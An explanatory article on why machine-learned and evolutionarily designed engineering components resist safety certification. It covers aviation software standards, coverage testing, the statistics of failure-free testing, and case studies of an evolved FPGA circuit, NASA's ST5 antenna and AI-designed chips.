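# Verifying and validating engineering components derived from machine learning: why learned designs resist certification

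## What certification asks of a component and what training provides

Machine learning produces software by adjusting a program to fit examples, rather than having a person write its rules. Engineers now use it to make parts for aircraft, cars and other machines whose failure can kill people. Someone has to show that such a part is safe before it goes into service, and the accepted methods for doing so were developed for parts that people designed deliberately, one requirement at a time. Most of the difficulty in certifying machine-learned parts arises because training does not produce them this way.

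Verification means showing that a component meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that those requirements are the right ones for the intended use. Certification is a regulator's finding that the product complies with the safety rules. To verify a hospital lift, for example, an engineer loads it with the specified weight and measures whether it stops level with the floor. If the doors are exactly as wide as the specification requires but too narrow for a bed with a ventilator beside it, the specification fails validation. An inspector compares the lift with the safety code and decides whether to certify it.

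Safety rules often state a required result and leave the method open. A means of compliance is a method that the regulator accepts for achieving that result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes many of these for aircraft. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), for example, describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the general rule on aircraft systems. A company that wants to install a neural network may propose another method, but it must persuade the regulator that the method works.

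### Parts that learned, and parts that learning designed

In a learned component, a trained model computes the behaviour while the product is running. In a phone's face unlock, for example, a network turns the camera image into a yes or a no each time the owner looks at the screen. A machine-made design is a shape, circuit or program that a learning or search algorithm produced but that works without the algorithm. For example, a computer might find the outline of a bicycle bracket by trying thousands of shapes for stiffness and weight. Once the bracket is cast in aluminium, engineers can bend it on a test rig until it breaks, as they would any other bracket.

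Certification needs very different evidence when machine learning is only a design tool than when it is part of the component. *AFE 87* (2020), a report by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) with contributors from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, among others, uses the tuning of flight controls as its example of learning as a design tool. Engineers spend a long time balancing a flight control system's feedback settings in simulation, laboratory and flight tests, and learning may find good settings faster. The engineers then fix those settings in an ordinary controller and check it with the usual methods, such as measuring its gain and phase margins (how much the loop's gain and phase can change before it becomes unstable). AVSI considers the safety concerns minimal because the learning algorithm is not part of the system that flies.

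Some machine-made designs are harder to certify than others. Under DO-254, the guidance for airborne electronic hardware, developers of critical components use what AVSI calls elemental analysis to show that each part of the design relates to a requirement. A machine-tuned setting passes easily because a person designed the controller around it, but a circuit that a search algorithm built from scratch may contain parts whose purpose nobody can explain.

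AVSI expected aviation to begin with frozen models, which are not trained any further after certification. A network that kept learning in service could come to differ from the version the regulator examined. AVSI therefore recommends that developers collect data in the field, retrain the model on the ground and certify it again.

### How conventional airborne software earns approval

Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C from the standards body RTCA, is unusually explicit about how much evidence is enough. It is based on stepwise refinement.

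For ground spoilers, the hinged panels on a wing that reduce lift after touchdown, the aircraft-level requirement might be that they never open in flight. The developers derive from it a high-level software requirement that the program command the spoilers to open only if the landing gear is carrying weight and the wheels are turning above a set speed. Before a programmer writes any code, the developers then write low-level requirements that specify which sensors the program reads, how often it reads them, and what happens when a reading is out of range.

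Traceability is the documented link between all these layers, in both directions. According to the testing-tool company Rapita Systems, all source code must trace up to low-level requirements, those to high-level requirements, and so on up to the system requirements. In the other direction, a reviewer can start at "never open in flight" and find the code that enforces it. Testers also write their test cases from the requirements and link each test to the requirement it checks.

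After running the tests, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code and its decision logic the tests exercised. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski explains that code no requirement-based test has executed points either to incomplete requirements or to behaviour that nobody specified. He adds that developers also measure coverage because testing has to stop somewhere, and the industry agreed on coverage as the stopping point.

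There are three grades of coverage. Tests achieve statement coverage when they run every statement at least once, and decision coverage when every decision in the code also comes out both true and false. The strictest grade, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests in which each condition inside a decision changes the outcome by itself. Suppose the spoilers should open only when there is weight on the gear and the wheels are turning, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". One test with both conditions true and another with both false give full decision coverage, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires tests in which only one condition holds, and these reveal the error because the spoilers open when they shouldn't.

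None of this catches a wrong requirement. If the aircraft lands on standing water and its wheels skid without turning, the software keeps the spoilers shut as required and still passes every test.

The amount of this work a developer must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Safety engineers assign an assurance level from A to E to each aircraft function, and then to each piece of hardware or software that carries it out. The table below shows the levels with the failure rates that engineers customarily allow at each severity and the testing that Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists for software.

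| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Customary limit per flight hour | Testing of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | As B, plus MC/DC and a check that the binary corresponds to the source code |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | As C, plus decision coverage |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | As D, plus statement coverage, tests with abnormal inputs, and coverage of the data and control links between parts |
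| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | A test for every requirement |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

The limit for minor failures is more of a rule of thumb than the others. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the limit for catastrophic failures comes from. The overall aim is fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

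The limits in the table apply to failures of a function, and nobody claims to have measured that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from the rates of its parts. For software, AVSI points out, the safety assessment is purely qualitative and contains no reliability figure. It assumes that the level and the work it triggers give enough confidence that a design error won't contribute to the hazard. DO-178C doesn't offer guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics either. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, this is because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

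Structural coverage partly fills the gap. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA publication on the predecessor standard DO-178B, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write that nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software. The industry relies on structural coverage partly for these reasons.

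### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long formula. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. A developer chooses the number of layers and neurons, and training sets the weights.

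It does so with a set of N examples, each an input xᵢ with a known right answer yᵢ. The training program starts from more or less random weights w and computes the average loss:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for example i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. The program repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L until it meets the developer's stopping rule.

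The developer then measures the error on held-out data, which was not used for fitting. AVSI's proposed process uses three separate data sets: one to fit the weights, one to check the chosen network on new data, and one to check the finished software on the hardware that will fly. The developer ends up with a file of weights and an average error.

The average error rate does not show which inputs cause the errors. A network with an error rate of one in a thousand may fail at random, or it may fail on every picture taken into a low sun, if such pictures make up a thousandth of the test set. The difference matters to a pilot landing westward at dusk. The average also holds only for inputs that resemble the held-out data, which is why Europe's aviation regulator wants applicants to supply quantified bounds on generalisation (how well a model performs on inputs outside its training set).

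### Why traceability and coverage fail on a network

AVSI finds that the first problem in certifying a learned component is its requirements. People in a conventional project write down what the item must do, whereas much of that information for a learned component is in the training data. There may be no alternative for many of the tasks that make learning attractive, since nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, for example. But AVSI argues that a training set is a poor substitute for written requirements. It may be incomplete, nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will meet, and an engineer cannot infer a level of safety from it as one can from a specification. Human review is also less effective, because changes to an image too slight for a person to see can make a network's answer wrong.

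The layers below the requirements also pose problems. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, note that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any direct link from a requirement to the implementation. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, goes further and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant here, since neither the neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices made to satisfy a particular requirement. A reviewer can trace the spoiler program's comparison of wheel speed with a threshold to a requirement, but the only reason a weight is 0.0371 is that this value gave a lower average loss.

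Structural coverage fails as a check on neural networks because it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. A program that runs a simple network consists of a few nested loops that multiply and add. It has no branch for a particular situation, such as pedestrians at night, so any picture, even an irrelevant one, runs every statement. If the neurons use ReLU, the code does contain a decision, whether z is above zero, but one picture will normally send some neurons each way, which completes decision coverage. Because that decision contains only one condition, MC/DC requires nothing more, and a single irrelevant picture can achieve the coverage required for level A.

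In the spoiler program, unwanted behaviour would have its own lines of code, which the tests would not run. In a network, the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour, and every test uses them. Full coverage therefore does not show that unwanted behaviour is absent. Cofer adds that it also cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data, which are the errors one would most like to find.

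According to an FAA report, coverage analysis is meant to measure how complete the requirement-based tests are and to support the case that the code has no unintended function. It does neither for a neural network. Even for ordinary code, coverage never proved correctness, because a line can run without harm on one input and fail on the next.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether the existing standards are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that this review and the AVSI study, both from industry, found traditional assurance methods insufficient on their own. But the program that performs a learned model's multiplications and additions is still software, and AVSI holds that it should meet the intent of the current standards.

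Cofer describes a draft industry process that might replace coverage, built around three questions: how the network responds to inputs that fall between its training examples, whether a small disturbance of an input can cause a large change in the output, and what happens near the edge of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work. Mathematical proof can answer some of this for a whole range of inputs at once when the network is small, but developers mostly have to test large networks.

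### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

If examining the inside of a component provides no evidence, one can treat it as a black box, run it for a long time and count the failures. This requires deciding how long the test must run.

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a component with rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it without failure. Setting e^(−pT) = 0.05 gives T = −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p.

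| Rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours | On one test unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 × 10³ | about 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | about 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | about 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | about 340,000 years |

One failure along the way and the sum starts again, with a longer run.

Two papers published in 1993 made this problem famous. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, used a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single failure would take 1,141,550 years on average to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would be weak evidence, and a statistical test with more acceptable error rates required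 three, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also showed that the obvious shortcuts fail. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. For the first program, the trend line reached the target after 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. The calculated chance of failure is then very low, provided that the versions fail independently. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would. Showing that joint failures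 are rare enough runs into the original testing problem.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered how confident an observer can be that a program will keep running without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For this observer, a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of surviving a thousand more. Much greater confidence must come from a source other than the test.

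The number of years assumes that testing runs in real time. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than that, would get through 3 × 10⁹ hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their paper after two decades and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts remain, for instance about whether the test equipment and the procedure that decides which answers were right can be trusted. Simulation helps little with a network that processes camera images, because someone has to show that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough, to a standard of one error in a billion hours.

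### "Conventional software can't pass that test either"

No one ran the flight software of today's airliners for 340,000 years before it carried passengers. Regulators accepted it because its developers had followed a demanding process. Defenders of learned components can reasonably point this out, and it seems unfair to hold a network to a statistical standard that nothing else has met.

The argument is older than the current wave of machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini recall that some people cited work like theirs to defend DO-178B, arguing that since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, it must be right to certify without demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini were not persuaded. They paraphrased the official position as saying that regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot prove it, and so adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification".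 They say good practice is a sensible way to get good software, but there is little hard evidence of how much any given practice improves the odds. Their 1993 paper quantified the difficulty. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of success next time at (n+1)/(n+2). After 20 successes in a row, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next product will fall short.

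The process argument is weaker than its users tend to admit, even for conventional software, but it has some basis. AVSI judges that the existing techniques have been very effective at limiting design errors in conventional software. People wrote each requirement, reviewed each line against it and looked for code that served no purpose, which helps explain that record and gives reasons to trust the program before testing begins. Training removes most of those reasons, and AVSI finds no technique in current practice that gives equivalent confidence in a learned item. A developer who appeals to process then has to say which process, and why it finds errors. The loss of confidence also affects the larger system, since aircraft designers commonly run identical software on several computers in case one breaks down, and this gives no protection if the software itself is wrong.

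The reply is stronger at the lowest levels. Level D requires no structural coverage, so a network's opacity matters little there, and any developer could do the four months of testing needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻³. Cofer therefore proposes starting with level D functions, where software is already treated as a black box. He would also allow very simple networks, with a few well-defined numerical inputs, at levels up to A if the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour by proof or extremely dense testing. Europe's regulator is stricter and initially excludes machine learning from levels A and B. Although Cofer counts perception among the technique's strengths, he does not think complex networks, such as those that interpret images, can yet meet his requirements above level D.

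## A circuit and an antenna designed by evolutionary search

Computers were designing hardware long before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became common. One older method is evolutionary search, in which a program makes a batch of random designs and scores each one with a fitness function, a formula that measures how well the design does its job. The program makes the next batch mostly from the better designs, by changing details at random (mutation) and by joining part of one design to part of another (crossover). After hundreds or thousands of these rounds, called generations, the best design may do its job very well, but the program uses only the scores and produces no explanation of why the design works.

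Evolutionary search produced two designs with very different outcomes, a circuit at the University of Sussex and an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellites. The circuit worked on the laboratory bench but depended on its surroundings in ways that its inventor could only partly identify. No engineer could have justified the antenna's shape bend by bend either, but NASA tested it and flew it.

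### A tone detector without a clock

Adrian Thompson evolved his circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells that a computer can configure and connect by writing bits to a memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of an array of 64 × 64 cells (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours and compute any logical function of two inputs. Each candidate design was a string of the 1,800 bits needed to configure the corner.

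The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the gaps between pulses, or add a resistor and a capacitor as a filter, but Thompson's circuit had neither. Its cells react within a few nanoseconds, and it had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer than that. Thompson writes that many people thought this couldn't be done.

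He tested every candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulation. Each one heard ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = (1/10) |k₁A − k₂B|

where A is the total reading for the five 1 kHz bursts and B the total for the five 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. This formula rewards any small difference between the two totals. In earlier attempts he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and those attempts failed.

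The population had 50 candidates. In each generation the program kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents with good scores, changing 2.7 bits per candidate on average. Each trial took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. Thompson worked on another project during that time.

The best of the random circuits put out 5 volts for any input. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input to its output. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, though stray spikes remained until around generation 4,100. He took the best candidate of generation 5,000 as the final circuit. Its output switched cleanly between 0 volts for the 1 kHz tone and 5 volts for the 10 kHz tone.

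### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then tried to find out which parts the circuit needed. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells and wires. Next he had a program pick a cell at random and hold its output at a constant 0 or 1. If the circuit still performed as well, the program left that cell fixed and tried another.

The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no path of wires to the output, so the tracing had already ruled them out. Most of these had a small effect, such as an occasional unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. But performance became much worse when Thompson held the output of one in the bottom right of the circuit constant, although no neighbour used that output. He suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling,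 but did not establish which.

The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case was at 31 ± 5 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. This did not surprise him, because the circuit's only measure of time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

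Every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances, so Thompson suspected that the design would fail on another chip of the same model. He reported no such trial, but he did move the final population to a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip, where the former winner's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations, or roughly seven hours of trials, the population included a perfect circuit again.

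### Why the logic diagram was no help

Engineers can usually check a digital design without building it. They simulate it under a few simplifying assumptions: every signal is a 0 or a 1, cells affect each other only through wires, and in most designs a clock controls when signals change. Designers follow rules that keep these assumptions accurate. Thompson describes the usual strategy as breaking a system into parts that people can understand, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at each higher level.

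Thompson's search followed no such rules. A logic gate is a group of transistors that are normally either fully on or fully off, and digital designers avoid connections that would leave them partly on. The search tried those connections and kept whatever raised the score. Thompson calls the result a continuous dynamical system rather than a digital one.

A digital simulation therefore could not verify this circuit, because it leaves out effects that the circuit needs. An inspector with a complete record of all 1,800 bits could still have drawn the wrong conclusions. In an elemental analysis, for example, the cell in the bottom right would appear to serve no requirement, and an engineer might remove it and break the circuit.

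A more detailed model might do better in principle. Thompson notes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, which he considers impractical. An engineer verifying the circuit by analysis would need much the same equations, with values for the particular chip.

### The antenna for Space Technology 5

NASA built ST5, a set of three satellites of about 25 kg each, to test new technology. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design a conventional antenna. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn, Derek Linden and their colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, evolved another to the same requirements. Linden, Hornby and colleagues list almost all of these requirements in one paragraph.

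| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, all the way round | At least 0 dBic |
| Gain between 0° and 40° from the axis (added later) | At least −5 dBic |
| Standing wave ratio when transmitting, at 8,470 MHz | Under 1.2 |
| Standing wave ratio when receiving, at 7,209.125 MHz | Under 1.5 |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms |
| Mass | Under 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |

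Gain in dBic compares an antenna's signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions and whose waves have an electric field that rotates as they travel. At 0 dBic the signal is as strong as the ideal antenna's, and at −5 dBic it has about a third of the power. The standing wave ratio measures how much of the signal is reflected where the cable meets the antenna. No power is reflected at a ratio of 1, just under 1% is reflected at 1.2, and about 4% at 1.5.

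For the original mission, the team evolved an antenna with four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. The search built an arm from simple instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or rotating by a certain angle. The resulting antenna met the requirements and was going through flight-qualification tests when NASA changed the orbit. Webb, Carlisle and Slavin explain in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission* that the satellites were meant to share another payload's rocket to a high orbit above the equator, but no such launch became available. In early 2004 NASA moved them to their own smaller rocket and a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 km up.

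The new orbit required a signal close to the antenna's axis, where the first antenna was useless because a four-armed antenna of this type, being symmetric, sends nothing straight along its axis. The design would still have passed verification against the original requirements, which started at 40° from the axis, but those requirements were no longer valid for the mission.

The team changed the design to a single arm, without branches because branching wires had been hard to make precisely enough, and rewrote the fitness function. The new score was the product of three numbers, and lower was better:

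F = (standing wave score) × (gain penalty) × (smoothness score)

To calculate the gain penalty, the program computed the antenna's gain every 5° and compared each value with a target. The target was 2 dBic from the axis out to 80°, with a floor of 0 dBic. A gain of 1 dBic added 1 point to the penalty. The penalty rose three times as fast below the floor, so a gain of −1 dBic added 5 points. Shortfalls between 40° and 80° counted roughly ten times as much as those nearer the axis. The smoothness score penalised designs whose gain varied around the axis, because the satellites would spin and the signal should not fade with every turn.

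A search that scores designs in a simulator can settle on a shape that works only if it is built perfectly. According to notes on *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011), the team guarded against this by introducing random errors like those of manufacturing and using the worse score. Within a month of the change in the mission's orbit, they had evolved a new antenna and built a prototype. Webb and his colleagues said it resembled "a small tree made from a bent paper clip".

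### From the test chamber to orbit

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested the new antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves so that echoes don't disturb the measurement. Linden and colleagues report that the antenna met the requirements in these tests. Its radiation pattern was uniform, with only small ripples between 40° and 80°.

Each satellite needed two antennas, one on top and one underneath, so the team also measured pairs of them on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two of the contractor's antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, one of each type reached 80%, and two evolved ones reached 93%. Unlike the evolved antenna, the contractor's needed a network of extra components to match it to the cable. The team that evolved the antenna produced these figures itself, and the measured pattern it published with them is for another of its designs, not the one that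 flew. Its papers also differ on how well the early evolved antennas performed. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes their performance as comparable to that of the contractor's antenna, while the 2011 paper reports that they outperformed it.

An antenna's radiation pattern does not show whether the antenna will survive a launch. Carlisle and Webb, in *Space Technology 5*, describe a full qualification and acceptance programme for every component, followed by tests of the assembled satellites. The satellites were tested for random vibration, shock, heating and cooling in a vacuum, and electromagnetic interference. None of these tests depends on how the designer arrived at the antenna's shape.

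NASA launched the satellites on 22 March 2006. Each had an evolved antenna on one side and a conventional one on the other. The operators used the evolved antennas extensively before the mission ended on 30 June, and Carlisle and Webb write that the antennas "performed very well".

### Does it matter that nobody can explain the design?

NASA accepted an antenna whose shape no engineer had reasoned out, because measurements showed that it did its job. Measurements were enough without an explanation because of several facts about antennas. The same argument works only for other parts that share those facts, so it justifies measuring what a neural network does and ignoring its weights only if the network shares them.

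The requirements for the antenna were short and measurable, and they covered almost everything the satellite needed from it. Even so, the first search produced a design with a gap in exactly the region the requirements left out. A human designer might have mentioned the gap to the mission's planners, but the program could not.

The antenna's working range was also small enough to measure. It used two narrow frequency bands, and a grid of directions in 5° steps from the axis to the horizon has about 1,300 points. The physics of a small antenna limits how finely its pattern can vary with angle, so the pattern is unlikely to change unexpectedly between neighbouring points. The antenna's response also doesn't depend on what it transmitted a minute earlier. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, was full of feedback loops, and he reset the chip before every trial to clear any effects of the previous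 one. A tester would have to check whether the circuit behaves the same after a week of continuous use or a flicker in the power supply.

The biggest difference between the antenna and the circuit is how much engineers knew about the outside influences on each. Nobody could say why a particular bend in the antenna's wire was there, but anyone with the right simulator could calculate what the bends did. Nearby metal affects any antenna, as Hornby points out in *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, so his group modelled the surroundings and designed the antenna as if it were already bolted to the spacecraft. The qualification tests covered heat, vacuum and vibration because engineers know that these can damage or distort metal. Thompson could vary the circuit's temperature and its position on the chip because he suspected that they mattered, but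 he did not know how the unconnected cells affected the circuit, so he could not list every condition to test.

Someone could still have used the circuit by keeping one chip near 31 °C with a steady power supply and testing it thoroughly in place. But each new chip might have needed further evolution, which would have produced a new design that needed its own tests. To get a more robust version, Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped the search would find a circuit that worked on any chip of that type, but admitted that success was uncertain because he could not expose the candidates to every combination of conditions.

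The stakes were also low, because ST5 was a three-month demonstration with nobody on board. It didn't need evidence that the antenna would fail less than once in a billion hours. Stronger evidence might not have been hard to get, because an evolved wire antenna breaks or works loose in the same ways as one designed by a person, and engineers have long experience of those failures. They have no comparable experience with a circuit that relies on stray coupling between its cells.

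The neural networks most like the antenna are the very simple ones that Cofer would allow up to level A, because they have so few inputs that a tester can cover the whole range densely. A network that interprets camera images has far too many possible inputs for that.

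## Chips designed by machine learning

Nobody can test a digital chip on every possible input. Digital circuits follow exact logical rules, so engineers can prove some of them correct, but a proof requires a precise statement of what the circuit should compute. Google had such a statement when its AI system AlphaEvolve proposed a change to one of Google's processors, but a Chinese team that generated a whole processor from examples did not. Proof is less important for the radio chips that Princeton University researchers design with deep learning, because laboratory instruments can measure them, much as NASA measured its antenna.

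### Radio structures that look random

In a radio chip, metal structures between the transistors filter, split or combine signals. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of the metal determines how it affects a signal. Engineers usually start with a familiar arrangement and adjust it using trial and error, optimisation or experience, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton. The group instead uses inverse design, which starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it.

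Engineers describe that behaviour with scattering parameters. S₂₁, for example, is the amplitude of the wave leaving port 2 divided by the amplitude of the wave entering port 1, and S₁₁ is the fraction reflected out of port 1. A structure with n ports has n² of these numbers at each frequency. For a filter, a designer might ask for an S₂₁ close to 1 between 30 and 40 GHz and close to 0 everywhere else.

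One way to search is to divide the available area into small squares and let each be metal or bare. A grid of 17 by 17 squares allows 2²⁸⁹, or about 10⁸⁷, patterns. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta says that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms. An electromagnetic solver can calculate the scattering parameters of any one pattern from the laws of physics, but it is too slow to try millions of them. The researchers therefore train a neural network on the solver's results to predict the parameters of a new pattern almost at once. James (2025) explains that a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, then uses these predictions to refine the shape.

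The network's predictions contain errors. *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), also from Princeton, notes that accurate predictors are hard to train for free-form shapes. *A D-Band InP Power Amplifier Featuring Fully AI-Generated Passive Networks* reports a prediction error below 0.5 dB, or about 12% in power, at its target frequency of 130 GHz. A search also tends to favour patterns whose performance the network overestimates. But the network is not part of the chip, so a designer can catch its errors by running the chosen pattern through the full solver and measuring the finished chip.

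Amplifiers designed this way have performed well in measurements. Sengupta's group built a silicon-germanium amplifier whose maximum output stayed between 47 and 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 GHz. According to the group, no other reported silicon amplifier for such frequencies with a peak efficiency above 20% had covered as wide a band. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden similarly combined a neural network with a search to design an amplifier that delivered 14.5 watts at 2.9 GHz with 74% efficiency. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, have since applied the method to a type of amplifier that stays efficient when it transmits below full power.

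Sengupta says of the shapes, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. He also told Electronics Online that the software sometimes produces faulty arrangements or hallucinates elements that don't work, so people still have to oversee it. The group may be looking for a compromise. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio circuits, cites a 2026 conference paper by the group whose title includes the phrase "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive".

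The lack of understanding matters little for the metal structures alone. They contain no transistors, so they cannot amplify or oscillate, and their response to two signals together is the sum of their responses to each. Their scattering parameters therefore fully describe their behaviour at their ports, and a network analyser can measure those parameters across the band. An amplifier needs more care, because a structure that works well between 30 and 94 GHz might make the transistors oscillate at 5 GHz. Testers have to check outside the working band too, just as NASA had to test at angles closer to the antenna's axis than its first requirements covered. These laboratory chips did not need certification.

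### A processor learned from examples

Engineers normally write a processor's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog, and commercial tools turn this code into logic gates. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to design a processor without writing such code. Their program received only examples of a processor's inputs and the correct outputs, and had to infer the logic that connects them.

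They treated the processor as a table with 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. The inputs include the current instruction and the contents of the registers (the processor's small internal memories), and the outputs include what the registers should contain next. The number of possible tables is about 10 to the power of 10⁵⁴⁰. Some examples came from feeding random inputs to a simulator or to an existing processor with the same instruction set, and others from old test programs.

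The program builds a decision diagram for each output bit. It starts by guessing that the bit is always 0 or always 1. It then looks at sampled examples, and if they disagree with the guess, it picks the input bit xᵢ that improves accuracy the most and splits the function F in two:

F(x) = (not xᵢ and F with xᵢ = 0) or (xᵢ and F with xᵢ = 1)

The program treats each half as a new function and repeats the process. When all the samples for some part of the diagram give the same output, it writes in that constant and stops splitting that part. The diagram would otherwise grow far too large, so the program also merges parts that agree on every sample it tries, which kept the whole design to about a million nodes.

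The program finished in under five hours on a cluster of 68 servers. Engineers in Cheng's group needed about 5,000 working hours to design a processor with the same behaviour by hand. The group sent the program's design to a manufacturer in December 2021, and the finished chip ran at 300 MHz. It booted Linux, completed standard benchmark programs and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

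### How often one error in ten trillion happens

Nearly every computation passes through the processor, so its logic has to be almost perfect. Cheng and colleagues give an example target accuracy of above 99.99999999999% in some places and above 99.999999999% in others. Even such small error rates matter because a processor performs an enormous number of operations. The table assumes one operation per clock cycle and random errors.

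| Accuracy | Chance of an error per operation | Time between errors at 300 MHz | At 3 GHz, typical of a modern computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999999999% | 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 99.99999999999% | 10⁻¹³ | 9.3 hours | 56 minutes |

Some wrong results would be harmless, such as those the program never used. But if every error caused a failure, a 300 MHz processor in a level A aircraft function would need an error rate of about 10⁻²¹ per operation to meet the customary limit of one failure in a billion hours. That is a hundred million times lower than the better figure in the table.

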